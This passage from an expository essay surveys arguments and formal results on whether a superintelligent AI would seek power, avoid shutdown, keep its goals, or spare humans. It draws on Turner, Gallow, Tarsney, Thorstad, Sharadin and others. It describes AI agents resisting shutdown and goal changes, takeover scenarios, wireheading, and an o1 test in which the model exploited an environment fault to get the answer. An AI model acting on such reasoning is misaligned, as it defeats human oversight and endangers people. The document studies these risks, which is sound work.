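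An agent could also be a satisficer, a kind of agent proposed by the economist Herbert Simon in 1956 that accepts any plan that is good enough. A satisficer that needed a score of 2 in the first Bit Universe case could either leave H alone or burn it, since both plans are good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that one reliable way to get a good-enough result is to build a powerful maximiser. Yudkowsky makes the same point about lazy people, who might find that creating hard-working genies takes the least effort.

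### Goals that run out

The Bit Universe case with the spare region shows that much depends on whether an agent can always use more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares use oxygen as an example of something people want only up to a point. A diver with a faulty air supply will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land hoards oxygen canisters. They argue that limited wants like this wouldn't make an AI with many goals safe, because a single goal it could never fully satisfy would give it a use for everything left over.

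Even a goal that sounds finite may be impossible to satisfy. Bostrom's agent, for example, keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a superintelligent theorem prover that turns Earth into computers to become as sure as possible of settling one conjecture. A designer could avoid the problem by asking for 99% confidence instead of the highest possible, if the machine adopted that as its goal.

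Engineers have tried to build rewards with a limit. A homeostatic reward works like relief from hunger. The agent earns reward by reducing a need, and over an episode it can't collect more relief than the need it started with. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that, across several tasks, such limits didn't prevent wireheading, in which an agent obtains the reward signal without doing the task it was supposed to reward.

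In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), the economics writer Noah Smith suggests letting an AI change its own utility function so that it can become a "harmless stoner" with no need to pursue goals in the outside world. He also wants people to develop space faster, so that humans and AIs compete less for scarce resources. Such an AI would be harmless only if it didn't care how long its contentment lasted, because otherwise it would have a use for spare power supplies and defences.

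Developers have commercial reasons not to build AIs that are easily satisfied. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI which escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would count this as a failure and build another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also gives weight to the argument that strong incentives will lead developers to build AIs with open-ended goals. But some goals that AIs pick up by accident may be modest. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from a grader, which its developers can easily provide. The essay does not present this as a permanent solution, because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity might still take control.

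An agent with a limited goal could also displace people before it reached the limit. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one that wants the resources of only a few solar systems. It starts on Earth, and the most straightforward way to reach the others is to use up Earth's resources first. But an agent that needed only the output of one power station, and only had to be fairly sure of getting it, could leave nearly all of Earth as it was. People nearby might lose a small amount of land, and everyone else might never notice the agent.

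## What could lead it to spare or protect humans?

An agent might gain more from living people than from taking the land and energy they use. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that trade and cooperation help with almost any goal, just as resources do, so intelligent machines would have to become ethical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that J. Storrs Hall made a similar argument in 2007, expecting powerful AIs to behave well to profit from trade. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall also predicts that machines will become more moral as they become smarter. The argument from trade doesn't depend on that prediction, because even a paperclip maximiser would keep its bargains if doing so brought it more paperclips.

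### Trade

According to the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, which would have taken her 20,000 joules to make. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of the 20 it would have needed to make a video.

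Both sides gain at any price between one hamburger and four. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that the theory doesn't determine how they will divide the benefits, and a superintelligence would presumably bargain well. But even at the lowest price, the AI saves only about 15 joules. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos.

*Comparative advantage and AI* explains that, under Ricardo's theory, two parties can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone. But the theory leaves out force, and one party might do better still by killing the other and taking its property. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only while trade brings it more than force would.

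Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could profit from trading with Native Americans but could profit more by taking their land. A contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI* calls it "wildly mistaken" to think that the colonists did little trading. If they traded a lot, the example is more worrying, because the trade didn't stop them from taking the land.

The theory also assumes that both traders will survive, however little they earn. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* stresses that trade leaves each party no worse off than it would have been on its own. Once cars had replaced horses, a horse's work was often worth less than its hay, and it couldn't live on its own because people owned the pasture.

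In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) thinks that people draw the wrong lesson from our treatment of ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes or finding leaks in walls. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, but a superintelligence could explain both to us.

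Grace's best example requires no skill from the weaker party. If we could tell ants that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. A superintelligence could similarly pay people to leave a building site, and might find this easier than fighting them. But this works only if people have somewhere else to go, and the superintelligence might want that place next. Grace also accepts that we may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. Trade therefore protects people most while machines still depend on them to run power stations and factories.

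### A little concern

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. In a reply, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that killing everyone would give an AI a billionth to a trillionth more resources. He argued that the important question was whether an AI would care about people slightly.

A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods whose existence they doubt. He expects most minds to have a messy collection of preferences, and the more preferences an AI has, the more likely one is to favour people.

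An AI's preferences wouldn't be random. People would have built it, and it would probably have learned from their writing and dealt with them for years, so it is much more likely to have some preference about people than about an arbitrary arrangement of atoms. If its preferences were random, it would be unlikely to want humans in particular. Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault suggests why. If Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion things, and there are far more possible things to buy.

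Soares's better objection is that an AI might care about something that only resembles us. People who set out to preserve nature might end up changing it to reduce the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own tastes. Similarly, an AI that slightly valued human conversation might replace us with beings better at it. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI will care a bit about something rather like humans, but he doesn't count building an improved copy as sparing us. He thinks that making an AI care about us even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

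A weak preference could also be harmful. An AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might mildly dislike people. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than to 99%. In the Redwood Research essay on deaths from a takeover, Greenblatt guesses that one would kill about half of the people then alive, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. These are personal estimates, with no past takeovers to base them on.

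Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is war between AIs, in which saving a few days could decide the winner. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* adds that AIs may build many generations of successors, and that competition could gradually remove any slight concern for people. That loss seems likely if concern for people slows an AI down during a war, but in peacetime an AI that gave up a trillionth of its resources would be at hardly any disadvantage.

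### Curiosity

A superintelligence might spare people because it found them interesting. Human civilisation is the only one we know of, and an agent that destroyed it would lose the chance to study it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope, arguing that an agent can gather information without enjoying it.

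Any capable agent needs to investigate things. Humans and other animals often do so out of curiosity, but an agent could instead estimate how much a piece of information would improve its decisions and compare that with the effort needed to get it. Some discoveries are useful in ways nobody could have foreseen, such as treasure under an odd patch of soil. An agent that feels no curiosity could notice that odd patches of soil sometimes have something valuable under them, and adopt a policy of digging whenever it takes little effort.

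If a superintelligence found it useful to protect humans, it would have no obvious reason to make itself care about them as well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. Opening the door gets you into the car, but loving it wouldn't improve your driving, and you might start opening doors for fun.

An agent that studies people only for useful information will stop when it expects to learn nothing more that justifies the resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying recipes without repeating one. Once further improvements became negligible, it would make the best cheesecake over and over until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

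People are complicated, so studying them could take a long time. But researchers don't usually need to study every member of a species, and a superintelligence might learn what it wanted from a few thousand people, or from recordings and brain scans. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that AIs trained the way language models are might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did. An AI that enjoyed studying people would have a more lasting reason to keep some alive. It would not necessarily treat them well, just as people curious about butterflies have often killed them to collect them.

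### Limited goals

Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips would eventually stop recounting them if each recount lowered its score. Suppose the first count has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The recounts raise the chance of success by 0.0009, then 0.00009, then 0.000009, and so on, with the gain never reaching zero. If success is worth one point and the designers subtract a millionth of a point for each recount, the agent will stop after three, because a fourth would gain it only 0.0000009 of a point.

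With a "good enough" threshold of 99.99%, the agent would stop after one recount. In both cases the limit has to cover everything the agent might do about the paperclips. If the penalty applied only to counting, the agent could still surround them with guards.

Limiting a superintelligence's goals to one region of space is less helpful. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose goals concern only what happens on its home planet. It would still have a reason to collect resources from other stars, because it could use those resources to defend the planet and to run computers that work out how best to manage it.

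Valuing the future less than the present could make an agent either more or less likely to spare humans. Suppose that driving people off some land takes one unit of resources now and yields three units ten years later. If the agent values everything 5% less for each year of delay, the three units are worth about 1.8 now, so it drives the people off. At 20%, they are worth only about 0.3, so it leaves the people alone. But Bostrom points out that discounting doesn't necessarily make an agent stop expanding, because the agent discounts the resources a future expedition would use by the same factor as its benefits. Impatience could even make an agent more dangerous. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by a month, and Christiano lists unwillingness to wait among the reasons an AI might kill us.

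Yudkowsky doubts that developers will end up with an easygoing superintelligence, because training an AI to solve harder problems also trains it to persist. He cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found another fault that let it start a new copy of the software, and had the copy print the secret text it was supposed to find. This is evidence of persistence on a single task, but an agent could work very hard at a small task and then stop.

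A Redwood Research essay warns that if an AI has modest, easily satisfied wants, refusing to satisfy them can needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an adversary.

### Other powerful agents

A superintelligence might also spare people because it suspected that someone more powerful was watching. Bostrom mentions rivals on Earth or in space, and adds in a footnote that a superintelligence might give a significant probability to living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence.

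Christiano suggests that if humans keep control of AI in some possible futures, they could run simulations there in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated humanity. They would then give real resources to any AI that treated the defeated humans kindly. An AI that had actually won might be unable to tell that it wasn't in one of these tests, so it could have a reason to spare humans.

Even a very small suspicion that it is being tested could be enough to make an AI spare people. Suppose sparing them would mean giving up a billionth of the resources the AI could reach, and it would get a thousandth of them for passing the test. The AI then does better to spare people if it thinks the chance of a test is more than about one in a million.

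But the same calculation could justify almost any behaviour, because a simulation could reward an AI for expanding quickly or for ignoring people. Christiano expects tests of kindness because humans want to survive and would give up a lot to improve their chances, and other evolved species might do the same. That makes kindness a better guess than cruelty, but nobody knows how a superintelligence would estimate these probabilities, or whether it could detect a simulation.

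Bostrom describes a related idea that doesn't depend on a simulation. An agent might treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose, and act generously towards them because that would be evidence that they were doing the same. Christiano thinks such reasoning could lead an AI to care very slightly about whatever matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares says this reasoning has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined it closely. He finds it more plausible that an AI would store records of our brains and sell them to aliens, who might revive us in a zoo, but he would still count this as being killed.

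### A mother's care

All these reasons except slight concern depend on circumstances that may change. Hinton proposes giving AI a strong and lasting concern for people from the start. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he said developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

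Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

Hinton also predicted that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to lose their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Bostrom's point about agents keeping their final goals would work in humans' favor here, because an agent that loved people would resist any change that would leave them unprotected.

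But if developers gave an AI a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people, it would defend that idea just as firmly. Soares agrees that an AI that cared about humans and enjoyed having them around wouldn't kill them, but he says nobody knows how to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI without even the beginnings of friendship or family feeling would develop them later, so developers would have to succeed before the AI was powerful enough to refuse correction.

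The comparison with a baby is also less reassuring about control than about survival. A baby can make its mother get up at three in the morning, but she decides where it sleeps, what it eats and which rooms it can enter. Most children eventually grow up and decide these things themselves. People might never catch up with a superintelligence, so even one that cared about them might keep controlling them, like a mother who still treats her forty-year-old son as a baby.

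### Does being spared mean being free?

A superintelligence that kept people alive would still have a reason to stop them from building a rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring everyone closely enough. A commenter on his post replies that several superintelligent police officers for each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. If the commenter is right, an agent with a slight wish to preserve people might control them much more closely than an agent that only wanted their land.

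Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be unfree even if a superintelligence never interfered with them. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, about what would happen once computers had control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers respond by asking how to make a superintelligence kind. Sparrow replies that people would still depend on its permission, just as a kind owner's dog can run around the house only because the owner allows it.

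He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. A democratic government can tax its citizens without dominating them because they can contest its decisions and ultimately remove it, whereas a benevolent dictator dominates them even if he makes the same decisions.

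A superintelligence could ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow accepts that AI could be useful in this way, but says that people would also need the power to stop it if it failed to convince them. The literature on superintelligence generally assumes that they wouldn't have that power. Sparrow also thinks it wouldn't be enough to guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone. It would have to be unable to harm anyone, perhaps because its design made it impossible to want to. He doubts that people could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and making its motives permanent would also make permanent any misunderstanding about what people want.

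Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people could not do this with a superintelligence and would try to please it, much as dogs try to please us. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

By this standard, a superintelligence could dominate people without controlling them in the sense of limiting what they do. One that moved to a distant star and ignored us would still dominate us if it could come back and interfere at will. That would be a real loss of security, but a much smaller loss than living under constant supervision. Sparrow shows that kindness doesn't make people free, but leaves open how much worse some forms of domination are than others.

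Even an AI that sincerely tried to follow our wishes might have to make many decisions for us. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had made humans serve them. He assumes that the humans obey and asks what instructions the ants could sensibly have given. Seven fictional memoirs by humans who serve the ants describe the results.

| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
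|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Disease destroys colonies, and the humans never study it |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Familiar tasks, with science in their spare time | They identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it |
| Give information only | They can point out food and predators but can't explain infection |
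| Use their science, but only in ways ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the anthill and its surroundings unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, who never leave Earth |
| What ants would want if they understood everything | A council of humans decides, and sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

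The humans can save the ants from the fungus only if the ants let them take actions that ants can't understand, but then the humans make decisions that the ants can't follow or contest. The council in the last memoir tries hard to respect the ants' wishes, but Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what an ant would want if it understood physics, since it would first have to become a very different creature.

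Unlike ants, people can discuss their wishes in detail. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence won't be so far beyond us, and that with effort and help people could understand its plans well enough to have a useful say. He isn't confident of this, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its development. But people might be able to reject a plan they only partly understood, just as a patient can refuse an operation without understanding surgery. By Sparrow's standard, though, they would be free only if the superintelligence couldn't overrule them.

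## How likely is an agent with unknown goals to seek power?

Whether a superintelligence would restrict people or spare them depends heavily on what it wants, and nobody knows what a future one will want. Some theorists have therefore tried to estimate the probability that it would seek power by asking what share of all possible goals would give an agent a reason to do so.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The red door has a mug behind it. The blue door has a kettle, a lamp and a chair behind it, and the agent can take one of them. We don't know what the agent likes, so we treat every ranking of the four things as equally likely. Each thing is the favourite in a quarter of the rankings, so the agent opens the blue door in three quarters of them. It does this because its favourite is more likely to be behind the door with more things, not because it values having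 a choice.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which David Thorstad explains and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Their agent lives in a Markov decision process, the sort of model Russell used for his coffee robot. It moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward one step later counts for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to collect reward from then on:

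Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect if it starts in *s*. The definition subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only the future. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by probability. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

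Suppose the reward for each thing behind the doors is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent keeps whatever it takes forever. Just inside the red door, the agent's power is 0.5, the average value of one random number, while just inside the blue door it is 0.75, the average value of the highest of three.

The theorems don't require rewards to be spread out so evenly. For any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, 18 of the 24 ways to assign them to the four things put the largest behind the blue door. Turner and colleagues mean "most reward functions" in this sense. However the rewards start out, shuffling them among the states favours the option with more possibilities at least as often as the option with fewer. One option counts as having more possibilities if it offers a copy of everything the other does, once we relabel the states.

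A switched-off agent stays off, so the model usually represents shutdown as a single state with no exit. Almost any other part of the model gives the agent more options, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally "stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured, but didn't prove, that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

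### What counts as one outcome?

The three-in-four figure depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose the mug comes in nine colours and the agent can pick one. If we count each colour separately, there are nine outcomes behind the red door. Someone who thinks the agent cares only about whether it gets a mug would count two outcomes in all.

| How we count | Outcomes behind the red door | Outcomes behind the blue door | Chance of the blue door |
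|---|---|---|---|
| By type of object | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Each colour of mug separately | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| Mug or no mug | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The right way to count depends on which differences matter to the agent, and that is part of what we don't know.

Thorstad uses this problem to argue against the result about shutdown. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can wander through forever but never leave, doing only something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. It would then follow that designers could make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland. The number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do if, as someone might reply, a clever agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them about equally.

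The reply is more plausible than the idea that Dreamland would attract most agents. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't care which sheep it counted. It would avoid Dreamland, just as it would avoid being switched off, because it couldn't make paperclips there. But that reason comes from its goal, which we were supposed to know nothing about.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids counting. Like Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, it relies on the fact that if someone switches an agent off early, the agent achieves less of a goal that takes time. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. An agent that wanted to finish a census and also wanted to obey its owner might let her switch it off halfway through.

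### Random desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He models her desires by giving every way the world could turn out a random score. He assumes that all outcomes have the same expected score, that each score is as likely to be above that value as below it by any given amount, and that knowing one score doesn't help us predict the others.

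Gallow proves that Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer any act A to any act B as to prefer B to A. For every set of desires that favours A, there is an equally likely set with every preference reversed, which favours B. If Sia can only seize a power station or water a garden, the two choices are equally likely.

With more than two options, the odds can differ, because an act can be better than each alternative half the time and still rarely be the best overall. Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result is worth as much to her as that result, while an act with ten equally likely results is worth their average, which is seldom extreme enough to be the highest. If the values she gives to results follow a bell curve, the spread in an act's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which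 is 1 for a certain result and about 0.32 for ten equally likely ones. The effect can be small. In one example with three acts, Sia picks the most predictable 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%.

She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose tea or coffee, or change them in a way that will make her choose tea. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes, while changing them leaves only one, tea with new desires. If her scores for the three outcomes come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times in three.

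Sia's remaining bias is towards acts that leave her more choices later. Gallow imagines a game that offers her a different prize each day and ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and she has to take one eventually, nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting. If we know nothing else, we should expect her to wait on the first day nine times in ten.

But a bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk its life. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably pull the trigger. Gallow finds no general tendency for Sia to preserve her life, improve her mind, develop technology or gather resources. Of the five goals on Bostrom's list, Gallow's analysis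 supports only keeping one's final goals.

It isn't clear that any of these biases would turn Sia against humans. People might try to change her desires, which would give her a reason to stop them. But people react unpredictably, so attacking them could leave a lot to chance. She might also have fewer choices in a world without people, since agents force one another to make decisions.

Gallow stresses that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do either. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either. He also proves that Sia will choose any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of acts available. If killing everyone is one of four options, the probability that she chooses it is at least one in eight. If it is one of thirty, the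 guaranteed minimum is about one in 537 million. Like the odds for the two doors, this minimum depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

### The first step of a plan

One reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft Gallow published online for comment, objected that he had compared the wrong things. Sia may be equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans, but we want to know how many of her best plans start by gaining power. The two doors show the difference, since the agent is just as likely to prefer the mug to the lamp as the lamp to the mug, yet it opens the blue door three times in four.

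The reader suggested a model with a million steps, in which the agent makes small changes to a world described by a thousand numbers. It can spend a step on better technology, which makes all its later changes ten times larger. The reader expected that getting the technology early would serve most random goals. Gallow replied that more plans might begin with the technology, but those plans might also leave more to chance. These two biases would have opposite effects, and he didn't know which would be stronger.

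The reader answered that the model could be fully predictable and offer the same number of actions with or without the technology, in which case neither bias would apply. Whether technology helps then depends on the assumption that knowing one outcome's score doesn't help predict the score of a similar one. Other readers of the draft questioned that assumption.

Suppose, for example, that a machine must set a dial numbered from 1 to 100. With its present tools it can reach only the nine settings from 51 to 59. With better tools it could instead reach only the nine settings 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. If each setting has its own unrelated score, the better tools are as likely to hurt as to help. But suppose one setting, equally likely to be any of the 100, scores highest, and the others score lower the further they are from it. The better tools then get the machine closer to the best setting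 in 91 cases out of 100.

Most goals people can describe are more like the second case. Someone who wants a million paperclips will usually be nearly as happy with 999,999. Gallow's assumption is a fair way to represent complete ignorance. But much of what we ordinarily mean by power is the ability to reach distant parts of the range, and the assumption removes most of that ability's value.

### A wider range of lotteries

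In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has a randomly generated utility function. He also assumes that no outcome gets special treatment, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the scores of different outcomes are independent.

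Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves that goal as the one that doesn't. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. In the simplest case, which he calls inclusion, the stronger position offers every lottery the weaker one does and at least one more. An extra lottery can't hurt, and some agents will want it, so power in this sense is strictly convergent. Other agents won't care about the extra lottery, so power isn't absolutely convergent.

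Power is absolutely convergent if the stronger position extends the range in every direction, a condition Tarsney calls interiority. Suppose an agent can make any one of three outcomes 50% likely, leaving 25% for each of the others. In a stronger position, it could make any one of them 80% likely, leaving 10% for each of the others. Whichever outcome it likes best, it does better in the stronger position. The only exception is an agent that likes all three equally, and Tarsney has excluded such agents.

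He also considers positions that don't overlap, by relabelling the outcomes as Turner and colleagues do.

| What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in the weaker position, and more | More than half the time |
| Every lottery in the weaker position, with room to spare in every direction | Practically always |
| A relabelled copy of every lottery in the weaker position, and more | At least half the time |
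| A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | More than half the time |

Gallow warns that if power means an ability to achieve one's ends that requires no sacrifice, then it is useful by definition. Birthday candles that required no sacrifice would be useful in the same sense, but nobody expects superintelligences to collect them. Tarsney replies that his results do show what agents will sacrifice, since an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is stronger in every direction.

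He also applies the results to survival. A dead agent can't affect anything, so it faces just one lottery. A living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Survival therefore usually gives it more power than death.

This seems to contradict Gallow, who finds no such bias. The results differ because Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. For Sia, being dead and being alive but idle are different outcomes, and random desires may favour either. Tarsney treats them as the same, which is reasonable for an agent that cares only about paperclips, but not for one that might value its own death. He admits that his comparison is idealised and that real choices rarely add options without removing any.

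### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two positions in which an agent faces four possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to a half, leaving each of the others with a probability of one sixth.

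An agent that is easy to please might give three of the four outcomes a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, while one that is hard to please might give only one outcome a 1.

| Agent | Expected score if it can rule out one outcome | Expected score if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to prevent the one result it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants help reaching the one it likes. If we know nothing about agents' goals, we don't know how common each type is, so we can't say which position random agents will usually choose.

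The same problem affects predictions about how a superintelligence would treat humans. An easily pleased superintelligence might only want the power to stop people from doing one thing, such as changing its goals. One that was hard to please might care much more about getting new capabilities, and people might help it get them.

### Almost absolute power

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser can't be in a better position than this, whether it is easy or hard to please. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but Tarsney shows that being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive.

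How much an agent will risk for such power depends on what it would otherwise get. Suppose success is worth 0.99 to it on a scale from 0 to 1, and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it expects only 0.3 from leaving things as they are, it will try for power whenever its chance of success is above about 30%. If it expects 0.95, it will try only when that chance is above about 96%.

Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many strong agents, much like today's human world, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there is risky and rules out other attractive options, such as a quiet life, so the theory predicts much less about those agents. It predicts most about a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else, which is also the one people would find hardest to stop.

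An agent might also dislike power for its own sake, as some people do. Tarsney accepts that this possibility means we can't be certain what any agent will do. But if we know nothing about an agent's desires, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to love it, so he suggests that random agents might still choose power more often than not.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad doesn't think results like these support the usual fears about AI. He separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents with a wide range of goals. The second is that such agents will probably pursue power. The strongest, which would justify the fears, is that they will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. Each claim could be true without the next. For example, most people want a salary, but very few try to rule the world.

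He argues that Turner and colleagues' finding that agents tend to avoid shutdown would explain why an AI already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but not why it would try in the first place. Their definition of power also covers any improvement in an agent's ability to reach its goals, so an agent that keeps its options open to save whales counts as seeking power.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by counting shuffled goals. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. But his values didn't come from a shuffle, so this doesn't mean he came close to being one.

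He expects something similar of a superintelligence, arguing that even imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data should be enough to teach it that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But Dung's distinction between moral understanding and motivation applies here too. The example of the old lady works because Thorstad's upbringing gave him both. Neither the theorems nor his objection to them can show whether training will do the same for an AI.

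Tarsney doesn't claim that an AI's goals will be anything like random, and he leaves open whether developers will find it hard to align them with ours. He says a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow points out that a more likely act may still be unlikely, but this is reassuring only if the probability of power-seeking is very small, and none of these theorems shows that it is.

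### Useful compared with what?

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin 2024) attacks an earlier step in the argument. Bostrom's conclusion requires that gathering extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what "promote" means. The obvious answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but that leaves open what the act is being compared with.

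Comparing the act with doing nothing doesn't always work. Sharadin imagines Artie, who will get a job at Princeton if he does nothing, but will lose it if he does anything, even send an email. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin proposes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other particular act. For Artie, doing nothing promotes getting the job compared with sending an email.

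This makes some frightening claims much less frightening. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. But that gives us a reason to fear Brett only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, almost any agent would do better with extreme resources than with none, but it will rarely have to choose between the two. Sharadin suggests that we could even guarantee every AI a basic income, so that it never faces that choice.

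Sharadin rejects the worrying claim that almost any agent would do better by seeking extreme resources than moderate ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Even an agent with an endless goal, such as calculating digits of pi, may do better by seeking moderate resources, because seeking extreme ones is harder and can fail in worse ways.

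He also considers a different account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world fit that goal better. If an agent wants to count all the sand on a beach, each grain it counts improves the fit, but owning more computers doesn't unless that is part of the goal.

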